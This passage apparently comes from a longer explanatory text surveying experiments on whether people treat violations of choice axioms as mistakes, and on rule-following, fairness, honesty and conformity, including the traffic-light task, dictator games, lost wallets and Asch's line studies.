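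In the first stage, subjects decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. Under transitivity, for example, a subject who had picked A over B and B over C would automatically receive A instead of C. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, and subjects knew only that the prizes would lie between $0 and $30. Any decision in the experiment could be the one that determined their pay, so accepting a rule they disagreed with could cost them money.

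Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that gives C instead of A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Few people would want to follow these "control axioms" for their own sake. Anyone who accepted them was probably confused, saving effort or trying to please the experimenter.

In the second stage, subjects answered 33 questions about gambles, modelled on questions that had produced many violations in earlier experiments. In the third, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. Suppose a subject had accepted the independence of irrelevant alternatives. She chose a 20% chance of $10 when the other options were a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but she chose the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 gamble wasn't offered. The 20% chance of $7 is plainly worse than the 20% chance of $10, but its presence may have made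 the $10 gamble look better. The screen showed her both choices beside the rule and explained which choices would have followed it. She could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

About 85% of subjects accepted a typical axiom, against about 10% for a typical control. There were 468 conflicts with the real axioms, and subjects resolved them as follows:

| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the gambles to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
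|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining cases, subjects changed both the rule and the gambles, or changed the gambles in a way that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards. When subjects resolved a conflict with a real axiom, they sided with the axiom 79% of the time, compared with only 36% for the control rules. Still, 36% is not negligible, since it means that some people will change their choices to fit a rule that makes little sense.

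The conflicts that subjects left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some subjects may have wanted to keep the axiom as a general principle but make an exception, and others may have been tired. In a second version of the experiment, where subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved the first time a given axiom came up for revision and 65% the last time.

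### Which axioms people correct themselves to meet

The overall figure is 47%, but it varies widely between axioms and is low for independence, the axiom at the centre of the Allais dispute. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people that concentrated on independence. Three-quarters of them accepted the axiom and a quarter accepted its opposite. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was independence or its opposite.

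Less reflective participants were also more likely to revise in favour of independence. Among those who scored below average on a test of questions with tempting wrong answers, 36% changed their gambles to fit the axiom and 17% dropped it. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their gambles and 30% dropped the axiom. People who changed their gambles responded after 28 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for people who dropped the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that a quick response may reveal a strong preference for the axiom, though they caution that the evidence is only correlational. A quick response could equally come from people who saw a rule on the screen and deferred to it. Savage, by contrast, said he changed his answer after working through the problem.

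Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time, comparing each with its own control. The evidence that subjects were more likely to revise their choices to fit the real axiom was robust only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives in a new online experiment with 451 people, and again found that people tended to treat violations as mistakes, though the effects were smaller. Nobody has yet repeated the transitivity result with new subjects in this way.

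For the other four axioms, Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people see violations as mistakes. This does not show that people stand by their violations. Only seven conflicts in the original laboratory data involved the opposite of consistency, and only eight the opposite of branch independence, so the comparison could have missed even a large difference. Still, the result weakens a claim that has spread widely. Of 86 later papers that Bayle and colleagues examined, 55 cited the 2022 experiment as evidence that people regard violations of the axioms as mistakes or are willing to correct them.

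### Regret as a reason to choose the worse gamble

People can also have a reason for breaking an axiom. Herweg and colleagues asked subjects to choose between two gambles, with a single random draw settling what each would pay:

| | 18% of draws | 20% of draws | 42% of draws | 20% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, and the second only 58%. So the first gamble dominates the second, and on average it pays €0.36 more.

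The person may also regret the choice after seeing the draw. Someone who takes the first gamble has a 20% chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who takes the second can never miss out on more than €21. If regret rises in proportion to the amount missed, the first gamble is still better. But if it rises with the square of that amount, one large disappointment hurts more than several small ones. The expected regret is then 0.18 × 9² + 0.20 × 30² = 194.6 from the first gamble and 0.20 × 21² + 0.42 × 9² = 122.2 from the second. A person who cares enough about regret will give up the extra €0.36 and take the second gamble. When the economist Graham Loomes and colleagues offered a version with smaller prizes in 1992, 42% of their 90 subjects took the second gamble.

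Regret can also make preferences cyclical, because how much a person regrets a result depends on which gamble they turned down. In a 1991 experiment by Loomes and colleagues, 21 of 100 subjects made cyclical choices that regret could explain.

Economists disagree about whether wanting to avoid regret is rational. If it is, then under Broome's rule for describing options, "nothing" and "nothing, when I could have had €30" can count as different outcomes, and the person who takes the second gamble has not chosen a dominated option.

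### Counting people who turned the axioms down

Herweg and colleagues thought that the 2022 design had favoured the axioms, because an axiom may look especially sensible beside its absurd opposite and subjects saw nothing that might suggest a reason to break it. In their own experiment, with 237 people in Bonn, they left out the control axioms and described the gambles so that subjects could see what each would pay on the same draw. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. Subjects also reviewed all their choices for an axiom together, whether or not there was a conflict.

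They tested four axioms, defining consistency slightly differently from the earlier study. It now meant treating two gambles alike if they offered the same chances of the same prizes, even if they paid out on different draws. Acceptance was much lower than in Ohio, at 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. Because so many features of the design had changed, we can't tell how much of the fall came from removing the controls.

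Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject ended up accepting the axiom and changing their gambles to fit it, and intentional if the subject ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Each subject had a record for each of the four axioms, for a total of 948 records. Of these, 59% showed no violation and 16% showed behaviour too mixed to interpret. Of the remaining quarter, about 70% were intentional violations and 30% were mistakes.

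They could assign a little under half of the individual subjects to one of three groups. Of these subjects, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke at least one but only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one and only intentionally. The last group was therefore just under a quarter of all subjects.

The results depend heavily on whether we count people who never accepted the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at revisions by people who had accepted it, which leaves out anyone who rejected an axiom from the start and went on breaking it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom:

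| Axiom | Intentional, all subjects | Intentional, only those who first accepted the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Consistency | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Branch independence | 90.6% | 62.5% |

(Percentages are of the violations that were clearly either intentional or mistaken.)

Leaving these people out biases the count towards mistakes, but including them can bias it towards intentional violations. In about seven in ten of the violations that Herweg and colleagues call intentional, the subject had declined the axiom in the first stage and never changed that answer. These subjects may have disagreed with the axiom, but as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out about their own design, people may also decline a rule because they expect to follow it anyway or because they have not understood it. The clearest evidence of rejection comes from the remaining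 violations, in which the subject accepted the axiom, was shown their choices beside it, and then dropped it.

Another reason for caution comes from a further 112 subjects, to whom Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and odds, without saying which prizes would fall on the same draw. In this format, the consistency questions repeated the same choice between two gambles. Even so, 27% of subjects gave different answers to at least one repeated question, and about 71% of the clearly interpretable violations still counted as intentional. Regret can't explain different answers to the same question. These subjects may have been indifferent between the gambles, or not thought it worth going back to change anything.

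The result for branch independence is harder to dismiss. Nine in ten clear violations of it were intentional. Even among people who had first accepted the axiom, more than six in ten clear violations were intentional. People break this axiom when they choose A and D in Allais's problem, so the finding supports Allais against Savage. In the Ohio experiment, however, subjects conflicted with branch independence 22 times and never responded by simply dropping the axiom.

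### Arguing with people about Allais

The economists Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse took a more direct approach. They gave people an argument against the choice they had just made and asked them to choose again. Herweg and colleagues contrast this approach with the Ohio experiment. Humphrey and Kruse's design comes from a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who had only 29 subjects and didn't pay them for their choices.

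Humphrey and Kruse gave 147 people an Allais problem with real money at stake. The 60 who broke the independence axiom then read Savage's argument for obeying it, and 32 of them switched to a consistent pair of answers. The 87 who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for breaking it, and 33 of them switched to an inconsistent pair. So the overall rate of violation stayed at about 41%.

The arguments changed which violations people made. At first, the usual Allais pattern and its reverse were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people made the usual choices and only 11 the reverse. Many people gave up the reverse pattern, for which Humphrey and Kruse had no argument, and a good number adopted the usual one after hearing a reason for it. This suggests that people were not simply attached to their first answers.

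Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball surveyed people about investing for retirement, describing the same decision in different ways. Anyone who satisfied the axioms would answer each version alike. Without arguing for the axioms, they showed people where their answers disagreed and let them reconsider. Herweg and colleagues report that, on average, people revised their answers in the direction that independence implies. Other experiments that let people revisit their choices without mentioning an axiom have also tended to bring them closer to expected utility. Because the subjects never saw a rule, it is hard to attribute these results to deference to one, but we also can't be sure that the subjects accept the principle behind their new answers.

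Whether people seem to regard breaking an axiom as a mistake can therefore depend on the test. They seem to hold independence as a standard if we ask whether they accept it in the abstract, or whether they move towards it when their answers to two versions of a question conflict. Their commitment looks much weaker if they hear Allais's argument against it, or if we compare how they treat independence with how they treat its opposite.

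### Violations that people may not see

People who keep a choice that breaks an axiom are defending it only if they understand the conflict. In the Ohio experiment, subjects were least likely to revise their choices when the axiom involved mixing gambles. The experimenters presented independence, branch independence and dominance in this way. Dominance was the most popular of the six axioms, and 90% of subjects accepted it, but they left almost half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more demanding axioms even when someone points them out.

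The way experimenters present gambles affects how often people choose a dominated one. When Herweg and colleagues showed what both gambles would pay on each draw, 52% of subjects broke dominance at least once. When they listed only each gamble's prizes and odds, nobody did. The list may have made the worse gamble easier to recognise, but it also hid the information that could make someone fear regret, so we can't tell whether confusion or regret had led people to choose that gamble. Listing only prizes and odds doesn't always prevent violations, either. Nielsen and Rehbeck used the same format with different gambles, and 85% of the people who had accepted dominance went on to break it.

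The experiments agree that accepting an axiom does not make people more likely to follow it. In Ohio, people who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time and people who had not broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In Bonn the figures were 41% and 39%, counting anyone who broke the axiom at least once. Bayle and colleagues also found no connection in their replication. A person's choices are therefore a poor guide to the principles they would endorse, and vice versa.

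One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants gave a possible explanation, saying that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make. This participant switched all of them to follow the rule. Someone who can barely decide between two gambles may choose either on a given day, and may be glad of a rule for choosing between them.

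## Experiments that set rules, fairness and honesty against money

In these experiments, participants can earn more by breaking a rule, giving a stranger less or misreporting a die roll. The money they turn down roughly measures how much the rule, the stranger or the truth matters to them. Experiments in which a person chooses alone between gambles can't measure this, because they involve no rule to follow, nobody to be fair to and nothing to lie about.

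### Waiting at a red light

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) tested how many people would follow a rule when they had no ordinary reason to. They ran four sets of experiments with 14,034 participants, nearly all of them American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the main task, the participant sees a circle, a red traffic light and a finishing line. She starts with 20 units of money, worth $1, and loses one unit every second until the circle crosses the line. Her first click moves the circle to the light, where it stops, and her second moves it on to the finish. The second click works even while the light is red, and the instructions make clear that the fastest participants earn the most. But the instructions also state that "the rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green". The light turns green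 after 12 seconds.

According to the supplement to *Why people follow rules*, people who broke the rule typically ended up with 85 cents, and people who followed it with 35 cents. This implies that the rule-breakers finished in about three seconds and the others in about 13. Waiting therefore cost people roughly 50 cents, nearly 60% of what they could have earned. Everyone also received a flat 50 cents for taking part.

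Gächter and colleagues distinguish four motives for following a rule: respect for the rule itself, outside incentives such as fines, beliefs about what others do and approve of, and concern for other people's welfare. The task removes outside incentives and concern for others as reasons to obey. The incentives favour breaking the rule, since there is no penalty for going early and online participants, whom the researchers can't identify, have no reputation to protect. Jumping the light also can't hurt anyone.

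Of the 4,970 people who went straight from the instructions to the task, 70.0% waited for the green light. Another 2,762 people first had to answer two questions about how much they would earn by following the rule and by breaking it, and 57.8% of them waited. Some people in the first group had probably not thought about the money, but most people still waited after working out what it would cost them.

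This result counts against the claim that people are selfish, if selfishness means wanting money for oneself. It also counts against the claim that people care only about who ends up with what, because only the researchers gain from the wait, by saving 50 cents. The result is still compatible with people choosing consistently.

### Who waits, and on what condition

People who are alone and anonymous can still have beliefs about what others do and approve of. Gächter and colleagues asked 99 people who had not done the task to judge how socially appropriate it was to wait or to go early. Each judge could earn a bonus for matching another judge's rating, which gave them a reason to report the common opinion instead of their own. Nearly 80% rated waiting as very appropriate, and 90% rated going early as somewhat or very inappropriate. Another 95 people guessed what share of participants had waited,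 and their median guess of 60% was about right. So a pointless rule on a screen was enough to create both the descriptive and the normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a social norm.

Her definition also requires that people prefer to follow the rule on condition that others do. To test for this preference, Gächter and colleagues asked a new group whether they would wait if 0–20% of other participants followed the rule, if 21–40% did, and so on up to 81–100%. They asked another group whether they would wait if different shares of people disapproved of breaking the rule. One of the five scenarios was true, and participants knew that their answer to it would determine their pay.

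| Response | As the share of followers varied | As the share who disapproved varied |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 20% | 19% |
| Never follow it | 34% | 29% |
| Follow it above some threshold | 31% | 30% |
| No steady pattern | 15% | 22% |

The people with a threshold behave as Bicchieri's account predicts. Roughly a fifth of participants would follow the rule whatever others did or thought, and Gächter and colleagues treat this share as a lower bound on respect for the rule itself. About a third would never follow it, which is what a person who wanted only money would choose. The people with no steady pattern are harder to classify, because some may have wanted to differ from the crowd and others may have answered carelessly.

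Imagining other people's behaviour may affect us less than watching it. In a further experiment, participants did the task alone, then alongside one to six other circles that reproduced the movements of earlier participants, then alone again. Among people who did the second round alone, 77.2% waited. Seeing all the other circles obey made little difference to this share, but seeing a single circle jump the light in a group of two or more reduced it by about eight percentage points. When all six circles jumped the light, 55% of participants still waited.

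Seeing others break the rule may have reassured participants that nothing bad would happen, though the instructions had already made that clear. It may also have weakened the norm. In a separate test, people who saw others break the rule regarded breaking it as less inappropriate, but they did not regard following it as less appropriate. The effect lasted into the third round, when participants were alone again.

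### Harm, punishment and the price of obedience

Gächter and colleagues then added back the motives they had removed. In one version, they set aside $1 for the Red Cross and cancelled that donation if the participant broke the rule. In two others, they kept the donation and added a 10% or 90% chance that a rule-breaker would lose everything earned in the task. All participants answered the questions about payment first.

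| Version | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Basic task | 55% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a $1 donation | 61% |
| Donation, and a 10% chance of punishment | 62% |
| Donation, and a 90% chance of punishment | 78% |

With a 10% chance of punishment, going early pays 0.9 × 85 = 76.5 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for waiting. With a 90% chance, it pays only 8.5 cents, so waiting pays more. The stronger punishment led another 16% of participants to wait, so a good number of people follow the rule only when it pays. The weaker punishment reduced the average cost of waiting from 50 to 41.5 cents but had almost no effect on how many people waited, so people don't seem to respond smoothly to every change in cost.

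Even with the stronger punishment, 22% of participants broke the rule, and on average they lost money by doing so. Gächter and colleagues suggest that some were gambling on getting away with it, which someone who enjoys risk could do while still maximising expected utility. Others may have expected most people to break the rule. About 6% said they would break it in every scenario, perhaps out of defiance.

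More than half of the participants waited only to follow a rule, and protecting a $1 donation added just seven percentage points. Anyone who would have waited for either reason alone was already waiting in the basic task, so adding the donation could not change their behaviour. The small increase therefore doesn't show that people care much more about rules than about charity. If Gächter and colleagues had been able to introduce the donation first and the rule second, the donation might have appeared to matter more.

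### Objections to the traffic-light result

The most obvious objection is that the participants were just doing what the experimenter told them to do. Gächter and colleagues agree that they were, but argue that this is not a flaw, because rules are demands and the study was meant to test obedience to a stated demand. This reply is fair for laws and regulations, which also come from an authority. It is less convincing for social norms, which often develop without anyone laying them down, and Gächter and colleagues leave rules of that kind for later research.

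Confusion can explain only part of the result, because 57.8% of people waited after answering the questions about payment. A referee for *Why people follow rules* suggested that people had expected the light to change sooner, and would not have waited had they known it would cost them 60% of their money. If so, they should have stopped waiting once they knew how long the light took. But among 239 people who answered the payment questions and did the task alone three times, the share who waited rose from 49.8% in the first round to 63.2% in the second, and was 59.0% in the third.

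People might also wait at a picture of a red light out of habit. To check this, Gächter and colleagues replaced the light with a grey area and told 1,251 people to wait there until a cross disappeared. With the payment questions, 59.7% waited. Patient people were more likely to wait, but the result does not depend on patience alone. The economists Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov, whose earlier experiment was the model for the traffic-light task, also designed a task in which the rule is to put balls in a blue bucket even though a yellow one pays more. On average, 56% of people in five countries followed the rule.

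The stakes were small, and the reply to this objection is weaker. Gächter and colleagues point out that participants gave up 48% of their possible earnings on average, but 48% of a dollar is not much money. They did not raise the stakes, so we don't know how many people would wait if it cost them $50.

Most repetitions have given similar results, including 60.2% among students in a laboratory in Nottingham and 58% among Americans recruited through a different website. The exception is a 2021 run on Mechanical Turk, in which only 25% of participants followed the rule. Gächter and colleagues reject it because 60% of the participants had suspicious internet addresses and 40% said they had done a similar task before. Participants who were new to such tasks still followed the rule only 32% of the time, but only 40 people who did the traffic-light task were new and had no suspicious address, which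 is too few for a firm conclusion.

### Dividing money with a stranger

In the traffic-light task, nobody else's earnings are at stake unless the experimenter adds a donation. Two older games focus on how one player's choices affect another's earnings. In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. If both wanted only money, the responder would accept any offer above zero, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer as little as possible.

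*From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, a review of such experiments by Capraro, Halpern and Perc, reports that responders typically reject low offers and that proposers often offer half. A selfish proposer might offer half for fear that a smaller offer would be refused. But proposers typically offer more than they think they need to, so this fear does not fully explain their generosity.

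The dictator game removes the fear of refusal, because the second player cannot reject the offer. Many people still give something. The most common choices are to give nothing and to give half.

These results count against the claim that people are selfish, but they don't refute the other claims. According to *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, some economists first took them as signs of irrationality and later as evidence that people care about others. The later view makes better sense of the choices, because a simple dislike of unequal payoffs can explain them. Suppose that a responder's utility is her own payoff minus half of the amount by which the other player is ahead. If she accepts $2 out of $10, her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, which is worse than the 0 she gets by refusing. If she accepts $4, it is 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. So she refuses $2, giving up money to avoid the inequality,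 but accepts $4.

A dislike of being ahead can also explain why dictators tend to give either nothing or half. Each dollar the dictator gives away reduces the gap between the players by $2. A dictator who would pay more than 50 cents to narrow the gap by a dollar should therefore keep giving until the shares are equal, and one who would pay less should give nothing. Both dictators maximise a utility function that depends only on the two players' payoffs.

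### Fair shares in small-scale societies

Most of the early players were students in industrialised countries, who might have been unusually selfish or unusually fair. In 2005, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues published results from ultimatum games in fifteen small-scale societies. A review, *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity*, reports that much of the variation in behaviour between the societies was related to "market integration", or how far people's lives depend on buying and selling. The more a community depended on markets, the more generous its members tended to be in the game.

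This is perhaps the opposite of what we might expect if trade made people selfish. Henrich and colleagues argue that regular dealings with strangers require norms of fair treatment, which people learn and then apply even to an anonymous player in an experiment. Later work brought the number of societies to 24. According to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, people in more market-integrated societies divided money more evenly regardless of their income, wealth, education or age. They did so even when nobody could punish them, so Henrich and colleagues think they had internalised the norm.

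The comparison between societies can't by itself show that markets cause fairness. Markets may spread more easily where people already treat strangers fairly, and Henrich and colleagues think the influence runs in both directions. Fair-minded people might also move to places with more trade, though a study of 57 Ethiopian communities whose members are tied to their land suggests migration is not the explanation. Some research has found only a weak connection between markets and generosity.

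Another worry is that people who rarely use cash may not treat it as something to share. In *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared*, people in Poland and Tsimane' forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon played dictator games with different kinds of goods. They shared these goods similarly, so using money probably does not distort the comparison much.

If Henrich and colleagues are right, people learn what counts as a fair share from those around them. This supports the social account but is compatible with consistent choice, because people in two societies could each maximise a stable utility function and have learned to put different weights on a stranger's payoff.

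### Dictators who may also take

Payoff-based social preferences cannot easily explain why giving changes when the experimenter changes the options. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) reports an experiment with nearly 200 dictators. In one version, described by Capraro and colleagues, the dictator had $10, the other player had $5, and the dictator could give up to $5. About 70% gave something, and the most common gift was $2.50, which left both players with $7.50. In another version, the dictator could also take $1 from the other player. The peak at $2.50 disappeared, and the most common choice was to neither give nor take.

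Only 20% of dictators took the dollar, so the chance to take money affected many people who did not use it. A dictator who dislikes inequality enough to give $2.50 in the first version should also give it in the second, because the payoffs from giving $2.50 and from giving nothing are the same in both. Different people played the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but no fixed ranking of the payoffs can explain why the groups behaved so differently.

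The comparison resembles Sen's story of the guest and the last apple. Giving nothing may look mean when the dictator can only give, but restrained when the dictator could also have taken a dollar. List's dictators can be consistent if that difference counts as part of the outcome, but they break the independence of irrelevant alternatives if only the final payoffs count.

Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people paid $1 to avoid playing the dictator game. Anyone who cared only about payoffs, whether their own or the other player's, should have stayed. They could have kept everything and ended up $1 richer than they did by leaving, or given the $1 to the other player at no extra loss to themselves. The people who left evidently wanted neither to share nor to refuse to share. The Ik similarly avoided situations that called for sharing.

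Even the names of the options can affect what people choose. Responders in the ultimatum game are more likely to turn down an offer if the experimenter calls this "rejecting the proposer's offer" rather than "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, participants choose between an equal division among three people and an unequal one with a larger total. They choose the unequal division more often if the experimenter labels it "more generous", and the equal division more often if the experimenter labels that "more fair".

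Capraro and colleagues conclude that the assumption that utility depends only on payoffs is at fault. Other decision rules, such as minimising regret, fail in the same way if they depend only on who gets what. The effect of labels also makes it harder to defend the claim that people choose consistently, because under Broome's rule, merely renaming an outcome doesn't make it a different one. A defender of consistency would have to argue that people learn something relevant from the words, such as which norm applies. That is plausible for "more fair", but it needs separate evidence. Capraro and colleagues report some, because in several of these experiments the wording also changed what people thought was morally right.

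### Lying about a die roll

The economist Uri Gneezy tested whether people care only about outcomes by comparing choices between the same payoffs with and without a lie. In his game, a sender knows how much each player would get from options A and B. The sender tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chooses. Many senders told the truth when a lie would have earned them more. Other people, who chose directly between the same pairs of payoffs without sending a message, chose differently. Capraro and colleagues infer that people are averse to lying itself.

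The sender may still worry about how the receiver will react. In a simpler method, a participant rolls a die that only she can see and receives money in proportion to the number she reports. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but knows that an honest group would report each number about equally often.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies that used this method or similar ones, with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. If the die paid $1 for a one, $2 for a two and so on up to $6, honest people would earn $3.50 on average, while people who wanted only money would all report a six and earn $6. Across the studies, people took a little under a quarter of the extra money they could have gained by lying. In this example, they would earn about $4.10 each on average.

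The most that someone could gain by misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50, but each extra dollar hardly changed the reports. People also didn't lie more with practice. In most studies the money came from the experimenter, but people behaved much the same in the dozen or so where it came from another participant.

Some people lied, reporting both sixes and fives too often. Someone lying only for money should claim a six, so the extra fives suggest that some people wanted to gain without looking like cheats. Abeler and colleagues tested this idea and several rival explanations in new experiments with more than 1,600 subjects.

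In one experiment, people drew from an urn and earned more for reporting one of two outcomes. Raising the chance of the better outcome from 10% to 60%, which made claiming it less suspicious, increased the share of people with bad draws who lied about them by almost 30 percentage points. Fewer people lied in another experiment, where a computer made and recorded the draw, so the researchers could later see who had lied. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. So although the amount of money hardly mattered, people did respond to the risk of looking dishonest.

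They also changed what subjects believed about other people's reports by asking them to read about an experiment and imagine different results. These beliefs shifted by more than 20 percentage points, but subjects' own reports did not. In the traffic-light task, by contrast, many people broke the rule after seeing others break it. Honesty in these experiments looks more like a moral rule, which people keep for their own reasons, than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. However, reading about imaginary liars may influence people less than watching someone actually lie.

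The lying experiments are therefore evidence against the claims that people are selfish and that only payoffs matter, but they provide little evidence about whether people choose consistently. Someone who gives a fixed weight to not lying, and another to not seeming to have lied, could be maximising a utility function in every choice.

### Lost wallets

Participants in these experiments knew that researchers were studying them, but in *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues tested people who were unaware of being studied. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. The assistants told an employee at each place that they had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left.

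The wallets were transparent card cases containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held the equivalent of $13.45 in local money. Cohn and colleagues recorded whether anyone wrote to the owner within 100 days. Employees did so for 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money, and the rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, some wallets held $94.15. The rates in those three countries were 46% with no money, 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15.

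Neither selfishness nor ordinary altruism can easily explain this pattern. Suppose an employee values a dollar in the owner's pocket half as much as a dollar in her own. Keeping $13.45 would then give her a net benefit of $6.73, and keeping $94.15 would give her $47.08. The more money there is, the more she should want to keep it. Most payoff-based theories make the same prediction, because most people care less about strangers than about themselves.

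Fear of being caught does not seem to explain the effect of money. Security cameras, other people in the room and differences in lost-property laws between American states made no meaningful difference to it. Over 98% of the money came back in the wallets that Cohn and colleagues collected, so employees were not reporting the wallets and keeping the cash. In surveys, people did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money.

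Cohn and colleagues propose that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held $13.45 than if it held nothing, and still more if it held $94.15. Concern for the owner also played a part. A key is useful only to its owner, and people were 9.2 percentage points less likely to return a wallet with money but no key than one with both. A larger sum can therefore make dishonesty both more tempting and more unpleasant, and in this experiment the unpleasantness had the larger effect.

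But the employees were at work, and for many of them looking after lost property is part of the job. A receptionist who is handed a wallet containing $94 may feel that her role requires her to act sooner than she would for one with no money. Someone who found the same wallet on an empty street might behave differently. Because each employee received only one wallet, the experiment also can't test whether anyone chose consistently.

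Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States. On average, the public expected return rates of 73% for empty wallets, 65% for those with $13.45 and 55% for those with $94.15. The economists expected 69%, 69% and 66%. Only 18% of the public and 29% of the economists correctly predicted that the rate would rise with the amount of money. Both groups were too optimistic about empty wallets, expecting around 70% to come back when the actual figure across the three countries was 46%, but they wrongly expected more money to make people less honest.

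## Studies of copying and conformity

A visitor who picks a crowded restaurant copies the other diners because they may know something about the food. People also copy to avoid the trouble or embarrassment of being different, as when someone joins a standing ovation after a dull concert.

Experimenters have two ways to distinguish copying to learn from copying for social reasons. One is to ask a question with an obvious answer. Subjects can learn little from others in this case, so those who repeat other people's mistake probably have a social reason. The other is to ask a question whose answer is uncertain and pay subjects only for being right, which gives them reason to copy others only when those others are likely to know more.

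### Asch's line experiments

In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of students to say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Only one person in each group was a real subject, and the others had agreed beforehand to name the same wrong line on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real subject sat second from last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. The wrong line was too long or too short by at least three-quarters of an inch, and students who judged the lines without hearing anyone else made errors less than 1% of the time.

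Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested 123 male students at three American colleges. They gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the rounds in which the majority was wrong. But 29 of them (24%) never did, and only six went along with the majority on all 12 of those rounds. Harford (2015), in *The truth about our norm core*, reports that psychology textbooks have tended to emphasise the conformity. Three psychologists documented this in a 1990 survey, and one of them later updated it and found that the emphasis had grown.

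The average describes individual subjects poorly. Nearly one in four held out for all 12 rounds, but only about one in 250 would have done so if each subject had an independent 36.8% chance of yielding on every round. Most people seem to have decided early how to respond. In a longer version with 36 wrong majorities, nobody who resisted the first eight gave in later.

Asch found similar error rates at all three colleges, although subjects at one college often knew the other group members and would have to face them afterwards. He concluded that the majority had a considerable effect on subjects' answers, but that what subjects could see for themselves had a larger one.

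### Why some subjects gave the wrong answer

Asch interviewed each subject afterwards. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes some who quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Some took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they had to hide. Many suspected that the rest of the group had been fooled by an optical illusion or were following the first person to speak, but agreed with them anyway.

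Some of the subjects who resisted also came to believe that the majority was right, but they kept reporting what they saw because they thought it was their duty. Following this rule about how to answer meant defying the group, so following a rule can conflict with conforming.

These accounts may not be reliable, since all the subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. Asch's variations on the experiment provide better evidence about their motives:

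| Situation | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| Main experiment | 36.8% |
| Subject writes the answer instead of saying it | 12.5% |
| One member of the group chooses an even worse line than the majority | 9% |

In one version, subjects heard the same answers from the group as in the main experiment but wrote their own down, so the group could not hear them. The error rate fell by about two-thirds, which suggests that most of the errors in the main experiment came from having to disagree aloud. However, only 14 people took part in this version, and all but one assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. Some of the remaining errors may therefore also have come from a fear of looking foolish.

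The result when one person chose an even worse line also suggests a social motive. Someone who picks the worst line on the card does not help the subject find the right one, but the subject is no longer alone in disagreeing with the majority. A partner who answered correctly reduced errors to about a quarter of their usual level. If the partner then joined the majority, the subject's errors rose to roughly what they would have been without a partner. Similarly, in the traffic-light task, one circle jumping the light was enough to make some people stop waiting.

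The effect of group size is harder to interpret. People who copied for information might yield more often to fifteen people than to three, because fifteen independent witnesses are better evidence. But subjects who thought that everyone was following the first speaker would have had no reason to trust fifteen people more than three. Embarrassment might also stop growing after the first few opponents.

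### Paying people for the right answer

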